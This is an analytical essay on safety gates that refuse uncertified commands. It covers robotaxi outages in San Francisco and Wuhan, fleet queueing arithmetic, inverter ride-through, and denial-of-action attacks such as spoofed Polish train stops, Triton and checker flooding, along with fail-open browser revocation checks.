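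Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service prevents new trips but leaves the cars on the road. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager told a city hearing the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders could reach their destinations.

Critics thought the failure was foreseeable. Koopman said the cars' software did not seem to be at fault and called it an "operational management failure", according to Fortune (2025). In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he described the evening as a preview of what an earthquake would do. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, pointed out in the same article that California loses power all the time. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests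 when staff have more than they can handle, which can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed Waymo cars blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. The 7,000 crossings support Waymo's position on the driving itself, but they don't address the critics' complaint that the company had let its cars depend on a service that would be busiest in an emergency.

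### How the queue grows

Real request rates are not public, so the figures below are invented. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance in early 2026, but none disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

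Suppose that staff can clear 40 requests a minute and that 20 arrive in normal conditions. Half the staff's time is spare, and hardly anyone waits. Then the signals go dark and 60 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after t minutes

requests waiting = 20t

wait for a new request = 20t / 40 = t/2 minutes

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one waits 15 minutes. If the power then returns and arrivals drop back to 20 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 20 a minute and clears in another half hour. If staff could handle 50 requests a minute instead of 40, only 300 would be waiting after half an hour, and a new one would wait 6 minutes.

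This assumes a fleet so large that waiting cars don't affect the rate of new requests. In a fleet of 900 cars that each send one request per 15 minutes of driving, requests also start at 60 a minute. But waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off once arrivals fall to 40 a minute. From then on, 600 cars are driving at any moment and 300, a third of the fleet, are standing in the road, each for 7.5 minutes.

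*Beyond Safety Drivers*, by Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), studies how many remote staff are needed to assist driverless cars when requests arrive in large batches. As the batches grow, the queue behaves more and more like a reservoir that rises suddenly with each inflow and then drains. Each batch in their study comes from a single car whose software sends many possible futures to many people at once, but they note that disasters produce large batches too. They conclude that remote staff are far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. The efficiency comes from sharing staff between cars, which also means that requests may have to queue.

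A proof-gated car has much less time. Suppose that 900 cars each request ten certificates a second, or 9,000 a second in total, and that the prover can deliver only 6,000 a second. The ratio is the same as before, so a new request waits half as long as the overload has lasted. After 2.8 seconds, the wait reaches 1.4 seconds, the longest that the car with 40 m of clear road could wait. If the prover handles requests in order of arrival, every certificate from then on is out of date when it arrives, and the whole fleet brakes.

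The prover can avoid this without more computing power by discarding a request as soon as the same car sends a newer one, and by taking the cars in turn. It can still answer two out of every three requests in time. Each car can miss thirteen certificates in a row without braking, so almost no cars would have to stop.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped taxis at 100 or more, and that local media wrote of passengers trapped for nearly two hours.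 The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that one passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". It left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system had responded. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

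The cause is not publicly known. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" while they were still investigating, a phrase that could mean almost anything. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. That fits the recorded message, but it is only his opinion. If he is right, the Wuhan outage resembles a proof-gated fleet losing its network more closely than the San Francisco incident does.

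The regulatory response is also known mainly from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. By late July, some cities were issuing permits after an industry-wide review, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause of the outage by then.

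### Later stops in San Francisco

Heavy traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some ran out of power while idling and blocked the road for hours. A stopped car's computers and heating still use the battery, and once the battery is empty, the car cannot move even when permission arrives. A waiting device therefore has to keep enough energy in reserve to get out of the way.

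On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the city. One Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several cars got stuck, far fewer than in the blackout. Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Before the next storm, it agreed to pause the service from Monday 23 November (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A car that is in its depot when the trouble starts is already in a safe state, but keeping cars there in advance only works for events that can be forecast, which includes storms but not substation fires.

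### Solar inverters and riding through

On an electricity grid, a device that disconnects at the first sign of trouble does not always make things safer. A solar inverter turns direct current from panels into alternating current for the grid. The 2003 edition of the American standard IEEE 1547 required small generators to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency left a normal range. This protected equipment, as well as repair crews who might otherwise work on a live line they believed was dead. While solar power was rare, the grid lost little when an inverter disconnected.

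Grid frequency drops when generation is less than demand. Each inverter that disconnects because of low frequency therefore lowers it further and brings the others closer to disconnecting.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared one of them in less than a twentieth of a second, but the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that the inverters had stopped on their own and that the fault had not disconnected any solar plant. About 700 MW was lost because inverters misread the distorted voltage as a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.8 Hz. Most of the rest was lost because inverters paused when the voltage was briefly low.

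Engineers then added a delay before inverters could trip on low frequency. In October 2017, faults during another California fire cut about 900 MW of solar power, but none of the loss came from inverters misreading the frequency. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 requires inverters to ride through many disturbances, staying connected for a set time while voltage or frequency is abnormal.

Germany had a similar problem with high frequency, which is a sign of too much generation. Its older rules made solar inverters disconnect at exactly 50.2 Hz, so a small excess of generation could have disconnected far more solar power than the European grid held in reserve. From 2012, grid operators had to refit many older systems with cut-off points spread up to 51.5 Hz. Suppose 12,000 MW of panels have thresholds spread evenly from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz. Each rise of 0.01 Hz then disconnects 100 MW, rather than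 all 12,000 MW disconnecting at a single threshold, and the frequency stops rising once enough panels have disconnected.

Inverters are only moderately similar to proof-gated devices, because they react to their own measurements and don't need permission to operate. An inverter that stays connected for a few more cycles is also fairly harmless, whereas a car that keeps driving without a valid certificate may hit somebody. A proof-gated car can ride through a gap in certificates only within its waiting budget, but using that budget is especially valuable when thousands of other cars have missed their certificates too.

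### Remedies for simultaneous fallback

Staggering is easiest for events that the operator schedules. If 900 cars have one-hour keys that all expire on the hour, 900 renewal requests arrive together, and a service that handles 40 a minute needs 22.5 minutes to answer them. With expiry times spread evenly over the hour, 15 requests arrive each minute and no queue forms. Retries after a network failure need random delays for the same reason, or the returning devices will overload the prover again. Staggering the fallback itself is harder, because a car with 1.4 seconds left cannot wait 10 seconds for its turn to brake. Cars can instead stop in different places. A car that sees another stopped at the next junction could choose a side street before the junction, if its certificate covers both options.

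When the network fails, where a car stops depends on whether it has local authority to finish its manoeuvre. As with the level crossing, a car should enter a junction only if its certificate also covers the way out. A better certificate would cover the drive to the next place where a stopped car obstructs nobody. If that place is 150 m ahead, a car at 15 m/s needs about 11 seconds to drive there and stop, compared with 3.9 seconds in the earlier example, so on busy streets the prover will often fail to find such a proof. Zhu thought that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside. Smith wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably should not count as level 4, the level at which a car needs no human as a fallback.

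Operators need enough spare checking capacity to handle the surge. In the worked example, the service needs to give 60 answers a minute to prevent a backlog, three times its normal load, so two-thirds of the staff would usually have nothing to do. Adding provers is easier than adding staff because an operator can rent more computers within minutes, but a proof-gated car would need them within seconds.

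Reducing the number of questions cars ask can be more effective than adding staff to answer them. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. One decision for the whole fleet replaces thousands of separate confirmations. For a proof-gated fleet, the equivalent would be a safety rule for dark signals that engineers have verified in advance and the cars store on board. But if a fleet-wide message is wrong, all the cars will make the same mistake, so they should check it against what their own cameras show at each junction.

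Priority helps the most dangerous cases and delays the others only slightly. Suppose 3 of the 60 requests each minute come from cars in especially bad places, such as in front of a fire station. If staff take those first, they can answer 37 of the other 57 requests each minute. After half an hour there are still 600 requests in the queue, and an ordinary car waits 16.2 minutes instead of 15, but an urgent one waits only seconds for somebody to be free. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

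The emergency services need a separate line, since a dispatcher may know about an ambulance that the car cannot see. KQED reported that a 2024 state law required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. SFMTA also wants operators' emergency plans to grow with their fleets and to include joint exercises with the city. These exercises should include a complete loss of the network, which an attacker could cause on purpose, because neither priority nor spare capacity helps a car that cannot send a request.

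## Blocking certificates as an attack

An attacker who cannot forge a proof can still stop a proof-gated device by keeping valid certificates from arriving in time or from passing the check. The gate then refuses every command. Denial of action attacks work this way, stopping a device from acting by making its safety check fail or never finish. The last premise of the argument for refusing by default is that nobody can cause refusals at will, and these attacks undermine it.

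The gate's own logic makes blocking easier than hijacking. A command runs only if

the certificate arrives ∧ it arrives in time ∧ it passes the check

An attacker can make the machine do something harmful only by making all three conditions true for a harmful command, and a sound checker with a correct model rules out the third. Stopping the machine only requires making one condition false for the good commands. Each condition a designer adds, such as a second signature or a stricter time limit, therefore makes the machine harder to hijack but easier to block.

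Attackers can also choose when to block certificates. Suppose the patient-lifting robot from the earlier example makes one transfer every ten minutes, and for 10 seconds during each transfer it has nowhere to put the patient down. A network failure at a random time has a 1 in 60 chance of starting in those 10 seconds, but an attacker who can see the robot can wait for them. Failure statistics from normal operation are therefore a poor guide to the harm a deliberate stop will do.

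### Where an attacker can block a certificate

| Point of attack | Effect | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Certificates do not arrive | A backup stored on board; a second, different link |
| Prover | It goes down or is too busy to answer | Spare provers; a quota for each device that sends requests |
| Checker | Valid certificates wait behind worthless ones | Limits on size and checking time; cheap tests first |
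| Clock and keys | Valid certificates look expired, or permissions lapse | Early renewal; a second source of time |
| Sensors | The evidence is too poor for any proof | Sensors of different kinds |
| Physical surroundings | An obstacle makes the command impossible to prove safe | Someone who can clear it; a fallback that ends when it has gone |

The proof by induction for the stored backup does not depend on why a check failed, so it still applies if an attacker disables the link, the prover or the checker. The car stops where its last certificate proved it could. But the backup itself may rely on sensors and clocks, so an attack on those could make it fail. For example, a car whose clock runs slow will overestimate how long it can wait and brake too late.

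### False stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains respond to a radio-stop signal, which lets railway staff halt them remotely in an emergency. In late August 2023, unauthorized people began sending it. On the night of 25 August, false signals delayed more than 20 connections in the West Pomerania region, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). That Sunday, police in the eastern city of Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that the signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains.

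The disruption continued after the arrests. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that by 1 pm on Tuesday 29 August, the network's operator, PKP PLK, had recorded further signals in the regions around Łódź, Warsaw, Opole and Gdańsk. The signals stopped 25 passenger trains. A spokesperson for the operator said passengers had been in no danger, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

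The trains obeyed the signal without checking who had sent it. This has some justification for an emergency stop, because a check can block genuine signals. If staff send 100 genuine signals a year, and checking keys would block 1% of them because a key had expired or a radio was damaged, trains would miss one genuine warning a year and might hit whatever was on the track. A false signal usually delays a train by a few minutes. Railways can reasonably accept many false stops to avoid one missed warning, as long as the false stops come from mistakes and not from people who can send as many signals as they like.

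The comparison to a proof-gated device is loose, because an outside signal overrode the trains' permission to move, whereas a proof-gated device stops when a signal is absent. The device is more exposed in one respect, since an attacker can block certificates without imitating anything, while whoever sent the Polish signals had to imitate a valid message.

### Triton

In August 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malware now called Triton. These controllers halt the process when conditions become dangerous. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American analysis of the incident, the safety system shut the plant down safely when its code failed a validation check. The shutdown led to an internal investigation that found the malware.

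The failed check compared the application code on redundant processors, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Three copies of one checker give little protection against a bug that all three share, but comparing them can reveal that somebody has altered one. The security company FireEye, which investigated, judged with "moderate confidence" that the intruders had accidentally shut the plant down while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

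This case resembles a proof gate fairly closely. The controllers were checking their own code rather than a certificate for a command, but they stopped when the check failed, and the refinery had a safe state to go to. If they had kept running, the intruders might have gained control of the equipment meant to prevent an accident. But stopping also lets anyone who can make the check fail halt the refinery.

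The shutdown exposed the intruders because it was unusual enough for someone to investigate. The prover in the earlier example leaves about 400 commands an hour unproved, and nobody would notice if an attacker added a few more. A proof-gated device should therefore count its refusals by cause. Failed proof searches may be routine, but certificates with wrong signatures should be so rare that a handful in an hour triggers an alarm. After signs of tampering, the device should also stay in fallback until someone has inspected it, because resuming as soon as a check passes would give the intruder another attempt.

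### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel showed that people can stop a driverless car without access to its computers, by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty Waymo and Cruise taxis in San Francisco. KQED described one car that flashed its side lights and then sat immobile. The group accused the taxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2023), and timed its "Week of Cone" to fall before a hearing at which California's utilities regulator was due to consider letting both companies expand.

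Cryptography cannot prevent this. The cars' sensors worked, and there really was an object on the bonnet. A proof-gated car would probably have stopped too, since a prover could hardly show that driving with an unknown object on the bonnet was safe.

KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars stayed stuck until a technician arrived to reset them. If the cars had resumed by themselves once their cameras showed the cone was gone, a passer-by could have ended a stop by lifting the cone off. But a car should not resume so readily after hitting something, so the software would have to reliably distinguish a collision from a cone placed on the car.

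Physical attacks of this kind need people on the spot, which limits their scale. A Mission Local reporter watched one group stop two cars within 45 minutes, and its members said that company teams could arrive in as little as ten minutes. At that rate, the group keeps an average of

2 × 10 / 45 ≈ 0.44 cars

out of action at any moment, and stopping 100 cars at once would take about 225 such groups. A few well-placed cars can still do a lot. Later that month, the group posted that two stalled Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block had trapped the drivers between them.

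### Vehicles that lost their authorising service

Attacks on a central service reach much further. The Iowa company Intoxalock makes ignition interlocks, which courts and licensing authorities require some drivers to install after drink-driving offences. The car starts only if the driver passes a breath test and the device has had its regular calibration. Intoxalock serves about 150,000 drivers in 46 states, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026).

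On 14 March 2026, the company suffered what it called a "cyber event" and paused some of its systems as a precaution, CT Mirror (2026) reported. Service centres could then no longer calibrate the devices, and drivers whose calibration fell due could not start their cars. On 18 March, the company began granting affected customers a ten-day extension, and on 22 March it said that its systems were running again. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reported that thousands of people could not drive. By the company's account, its own precaution, rather than the intruders directly, caused at least part of the outage. A company that issues certificates would also have to decide whether to pause its systems after a break-in, since continuing might mean signing certificates for the attacker.

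This case is the closest here to a proof-gated device. It is also one of the mildest, because a car stays parked when an interlock prevents it from starting.

The number of drivers affected depends on how long a permission lasts and how early people renew it. If permissions last D days, everyone renews on the last day and the dates are evenly spread, an outage of d days strands a share of

d / D

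Some drivers in Connecticut need a calibration every 25 to 30 days, so an eight-day outage would strand between 27% and 32% of them. A day before service resumed, Intoxalock estimated that 7–10% of its 6,000 customers in the state, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration since the disruption began. This share may be lower because many customers have longer intervals. If every driver with a 30-day interval renewed after 20 days, an outage of up to ten days would strand none of them. A proof-gated device can likewise renew its keys and any periodic permissions well before they expire.

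Hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working in late November 2025 after their alarm modules lost a satellite connection. Drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities reported sudden engine shutdowns and blocked fuel delivery, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Some restarted their cars by disabling or rebooting the module. ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the cars could be immobilised automatically whenever the module lost its connection.

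The cause is unknown. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, thought it might have been deliberate, but no evidence of that has emerged. The module could not have distinguished a deliberate loss of signal from an accidental one. Treating a lost signal as theft makes sense for one car in a lorry heading for a border. Theft is very unlikely to explain hundreds of cars losing the signal in the same week, but each module can detect only the state of its own connection. An engine that cuts out in traffic is also much more dangerous than one that fails to start, so the module should wait until the car is parked before disabling the engine.

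### Flooding the checker

An attacker can also send the device more certificates than it can check, without interfering with the link. *A DoS attack detection method based on adversarial neural network* describes the general form of this attack on control systems, in which a flood of pointless messages keeps a receiver from answering legitimate ones in time. The survey *Security Control of Cyber–Physical Systems under Cyber Attacks* says that a system flooded this way may not respond promptly to changes in its physical surroundings.

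Suppose the car's checker needs 5 milliseconds for each certificate, so it can test 200 a second. The car's own ten certificates a second take up 5% of the checker's time. If 1,000 worthless ones also arrive each second and the checker takes them in order, the queue grows by 810 a second. After half a second, 405 certificates are waiting, and a valid one that joins the queue will wait about two seconds, which is longer than the 1.4 seconds that the car with 40 m of clear road can go without one.

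Picking certificates at random helps only a little. The checker then checks about one valid certificate in five, and after about 11 seconds on average, the car has missed fourteen in a row and has to brake. A single long certificate can have a similar effect. If checking time is proportional to length, one a thousand times longer than usual occupies the checker for five seconds.

Limits on size and checking time prevent that last problem. The device can discard an oversized certificate without reading it and abandon any check that runs past, say, 8 milliseconds. The time limit will also reject some valid proofs. If 1 in 500 needs longer, the car loses 72 good certificates an hour. Its waiting budget can cover these losses if they are scattered, but long proofs tend to occur in clusters, for instance at a crowded junction.

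The order of the tests matters even more. Before it looks at the proof, the device can check the certificate's length, a short authentication tag that only a known sender could have computed, the sequence number, and the version of the safety rule. If these tests take 5 microseconds in all, a thousand worthless certificates arriving each second take 5 milliseconds to reject instead of 5 seconds. The attacker would then have to send about 190,000 a second, rather than 190, to use up the checker's spare time.

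The tag removes some of the appeal of proof-carrying code, which is that a proof's origin doesn't matter. Origin still doesn't matter for safety, because the checker would catch a bad proof from anyone, but it does matter for availability, because the device can't read everything that strangers send. A known prover can turn hostile, so each sender also needs a quota, and the main prover needs a reserved share of the checker's time.

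An attacker can also exploit quotas and bans if the device can't authenticate senders. The earlier advice was to ignore a prover that has sent several invalid proofs. Without authentication tags, an attacker could send invalid proofs in the good prover's name until the device ignored that prover. The device should therefore count an invalid proof against a prover only if the tag shows that the prover sent it.

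Cars that exchange safety messages already have to limit how many they check. In the usual designs, each car broadcasts its position and speed about ten times a second and signs every message. A car with 100 others in range receives about 1,000 signatures a second, even without an attacker. If checking one took 2 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), the car could keep up with only half of them. One solution is to check on demand, verifying a message only when it would lead to a warning or braking. A proof-gated device has a similar problem, although a signature shows only who sent a message, while a certificate shows that an action is safe. The device must check the certificate for any command it is about to execute, but it can skip older certificates that a newer one has replaced.

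### How much interruption a control loop can survive

Random losses are a poor model of an attacker. If the network loses 1% of certificates independently, the chance of losing all fourteen in a given run is 10⁻²⁸. An attacker can block fourteen in a row, which is only 0.04% of the 36,000 certificates the car requests in an hour. This would make the car brake but barely change the average loss rate.

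Control theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that make no assumption about the attacker's strategy. The best-known result is due to De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*. They consider a linear machine whose controller communicates over a network. When an attacker interrupts the network, no measurement or command gets through, and the actuator holds the last command it received. They limit only how often interruptions start and how long they last in total. In any period of length t,

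number of interruptions ≤ η + t/τ_D

total interrupted time ≤ κ + t/T

Here τ_D is the average time between the starts of interruptions, 1/T is the average share of time lost, and η and κ allow for temporary bursts. The machine remains stable if

Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

where Δ* is the longest gap between attempts to get through during an interruption. The other two quantities describe a measure of the machine's squared deviation from its target. It shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁ while updates arrive and grows at a rate of at most ω₂ while they don't.

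The right-hand side comes from balancing the two rates. If the machine goes without updates for a fraction f of the time, its deviations shrink overall as long as

ω₂f < ω₁(1 − f)

which rearranges to f < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂). The left-hand side is the fraction f that the attacker can achieve. Each interruption costs its own length plus up to Δ* more, because the next attempt may not come immediately after the network recovers.

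*Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) points out that, for this reason, many short interruptions can be worse than a few long ones with the same total length. For example, a machine with ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 4 per second can tolerate a loss of up to 20%. Suppose an attacker can interrupt the network for one second in every ten.

| Pattern in every 10 seconds | Retry interval | Δ*/τ_D + 1/T | Stability guaranteed? |
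|---|---|---|---|
| One interruption of 1 s | 0.1 s | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 | Yes |
| Twenty interruptions of 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | No |
| Twenty interruptions of 0.05 s | 0.02 s | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | Yes |

Retrying faster during an interruption restores the guarantee, but it conflicts with the earlier advice to retry less often when the network is congested. Thousands of devices each retrying 50 times a second could block the network by themselves, so fast retries suit a private link better than a shared one.

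For one unstable example machine, the bound guarantees stability only if interruptions take up no more than about 3% of the time. In a simulation, the same machine coped with interruptions that covered about 42%. But De Persis and Tesi generated those interruptions at random, and an attacker who knew the machine could time them to do more harm. The 3% holds for any timing, so it is the safer figure to design for. *Networked control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear machines. *An Overview on Denial-of-Service Attacks in Control Systems* (Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa, 2019) describes work by other researchers, who model the attacker as a player in a game or put limits on the probability of long failures.

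For a proof-gated device, a missing, late or rejected certificate counts as an interruption. A single long interruption can cause a failure even if the loop is stable. In the first row of the table, the machine may go 1.1 seconds without an update, and its deviation can grow ninefold in that time. The loop is stable because the deviation then shrinks about 86-fold before the next interruption. But if the machine is a robot that can recover from a lean of at most 10°, a lean of 2° could become 18° and the robot would fall. The designer therefore needs a limit on the longest single interruption, which the waiting budget provides, as well as De Persis and Tesi's limit on the average.

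The second is that the bound assumes an actuator that can only hold its last command. A device with a verified backup controller on board can keep its deviations from growing. If a walking robot's balance controller runs locally, an attacker who blocks every certificate can stop the robot from walking but can't make it fall. The share of time lost then determines how much work the robot gets done, and its safety no longer depends on the network.

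### Hardware that disables itself

The most drastic refusal is one that the device can't reverse. Tegmark and Omohundro would have hardware erase its keys when it detects tampering. In some situations, they would also have a device destroy dangerous chemicals or biological materials, or blow fuses that disable the hardware. Anyone who can set off the tamper sensors can then disable the device, a denial-of-service risk they concede.

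Tegmark and Omohundro reply that self-disabling hardware generally makes physical attacks less rewarding. The argument works if the attacker wants control. A thief who wants to steal a drone, for example, gains nothing from one with no keys. Suppose an attack costs the attacker c, control of the machine is worth G_control, and a disabled machine is worth G_stop. Without self-disabling hardware, the attack is worthwhile if G_control > c. With it, the attacker can get only a disabled machine, so the attack is worthwhile only if G_stop > c.

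When an attacker wants to stop the machine, the hardware turns brief interference into lasting damage. Such attackers are common. The cone protesters wanted to stop cars, and the Polish radio signals could only stop trains. Among the cases above, only the Triton intruders appear to have wanted control. Stopping a fleet might also be worth the cost of the attack to an extortionist or an enemy army.

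False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields, all of which vary a good deal inside a working vehicle. If each of 10,000 vehicles had one false alarm in ten years, almost three vehicles a day would erase their keys, some while moving.

They do ask for a precise contract that sets out when a device should warn the wider network of an attack and when it should delete sensitive data. A vehicle's contract could require it to alert its operator and accept no new commands at the first sign of tampering. The vehicle would then carry out its stored backup, and erase its keys only once it had stopped somewhere safe. The backup controller must not need those keys, or erasing them early would disable the brakes as well.

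The short-lived tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for AI chips have the same weakness, because anyone who interrupts the supply of tokens can shut the chips down, just as the issuer can. The harm is milder, since the chips are not damaged and can resume running once the supply is restored.

### Stopped or hijacked

The usual defence of a fail-closed gate is that a stopped machine is better than a hijacked one. This is nearly always true of a single incident, but blocking is easier than hijacking, so a gate may exchange a rare disaster for frequent stops. Let q_stop be how often attackers manage to stop a gated machine and q_hijack how often they would take over an ungated one, and let S and H be the harm each time. The gate reduces the total harm if

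q_stop × S < q_hijack × H

If attackers could stop the machine once a year but would hijack it only once a century, hijackings would do more harm overall only if each were more than 100 times as harmful as a stop.

| Machine | If an attacker stops it | If an attacker controls it | Is stopping better overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | Lost work | Dangerous DNA | Yes |
| Car that has not started | A missed journey | A crash | Yes |
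| Refinery with a safe shutdown | Lost production | Fire or toxic release | Yes |
| Train on open track | Delay | A collision | Yes, if it can still leave a tunnel |
| Car at 15 m/s | A possible rear-end collision | A deliberate crash | Yes, with a certified backup |
| Multicopter at 100 m | A fall, if the motors stop | A fall on a chosen target | Only if it can land by itself |
| Pump for a blood-pressure drug | Possible death within minutes | Possible death within minutes | No, unless a safe dose continues |

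For the machines at the top of the table, H exceeds S by so much that even daily blocking would be tolerable. For the multicopter without a backup, the two harms are of similar size, and a gate that attackers can easily block could make it more dangerous. Removing the gate would be a poor remedy, because it would make hijacking easier. It's better to reduce S by giving the multicopter a landing controller that needs no certificate from outside. The pump needs a fixed dose, approved in advance, that continues when new commands stop arriving. (Letting some commands through without a certificate is another option, with risks of its own.)

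The comparison also changes for fleets, because an attacker who takes down a shared prover can stop 1,000 cars at once. Unlike a power cut, the attack can be timed for the evening of an earthquake. S is then the harm from blocked ambulances and fire engines across a city, which could exceed the harm from hijacking a single car. Splitting the fleet between ten separate provers would limit one successful attack to about 100 cars, provided the provers don't all share the same weakness.

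## Acting without a certificate: emergency permissions and overrides

Some machines cannot safely refuse every uncertified command. A plant controller may have to open a cooling valve while its prover is down, and a car stopped on a level crossing has to get off it even without a certificate. Designers have four main ways to let a device act when its safety check has failed or returned no result.

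| Design | What the device may do | Example | What an attacker gains by blocking the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Anything the planner commands | Web browsers that ignore an unanswered security check | Every command goes through |
| Emergency actions | A few actions approved in advance | AuthGuard-R, a proposed gate for robots | Control over when those actions happen |
| Restricted operation | Its usual task, within tighter limits | US trains whose automatic protection has failed | A slower machine with less protection |
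| Human override | Anything an authorised person approves | Unlocking licences for DJI drones | A chance to deceive that person |

### Fail-open: browsers and revoked certificates

Fail-open and fail-closed gates both allow an action that passes the check and block one that fails it. They differ only when the check gives no answer, in which case the fail-open gate allows the action and the fail-closed gate blocks it.

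Most web browsers have long accepted certificates without being able to confirm that they are still valid. A web certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, so it confirms identity, not the safety of an action. If somebody steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires, but browsers have to find out. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the issuer whether the certificate has been revoked and receives a signed answer. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate.

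Adam Langley of Google explained in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why a browser shouldn't require an answer when it checks whether a website's certificate has been revoked. Messages get lost, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocks the check until the guest logs in, so a browser that required an answer would turn users away from honest sites. Attackers could also take down many websites at once by flooding a single certificate issuer's revocation service.

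Langley nevertheless called the check useless. To exploit a revoked certificate, an attacker has to get between the user and the website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. From there, the attacker can usually also block the browser's question to the issuer, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Suppose 1% of questions go unanswered by accident. The check then catches 99% of the revoked certificates that browsers meet by chance, but none of those used by someone who can block the answer. An attacker who can't block it may still be able to supply an old answer, signed before the revocation, because answers stay valid for days.

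Fail-open checks help when the attacker cannot block them. Langley's example is a signed program that arrives by email. To get past the check, the attacker must also intercept the recipient's connection to the issuer, which is much harder than sending an email.

Browsers now rely less on checking for revocation at the moment of connection. Chrome has not sent OCSP queries since 2012, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026). Google instead sends each copy of Chrome a list of selected revocations. The selection is narrow, as APNIC describes a list of 1,081 entries at a time when one issuer, Let's Encrypt, had 1,062 revoked certificates. Firefox keeps a compressed record of revocations on the user's own machine, which Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) calls fast and comprehensive. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states the aim of rejecting certificates whose status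 is unknown "to the greatest extent possible". Safari still sent OCSP queries in APNIC's tests, but DeBlasio's *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (2026) notes that issuers have been free to stop answering them for about two years.

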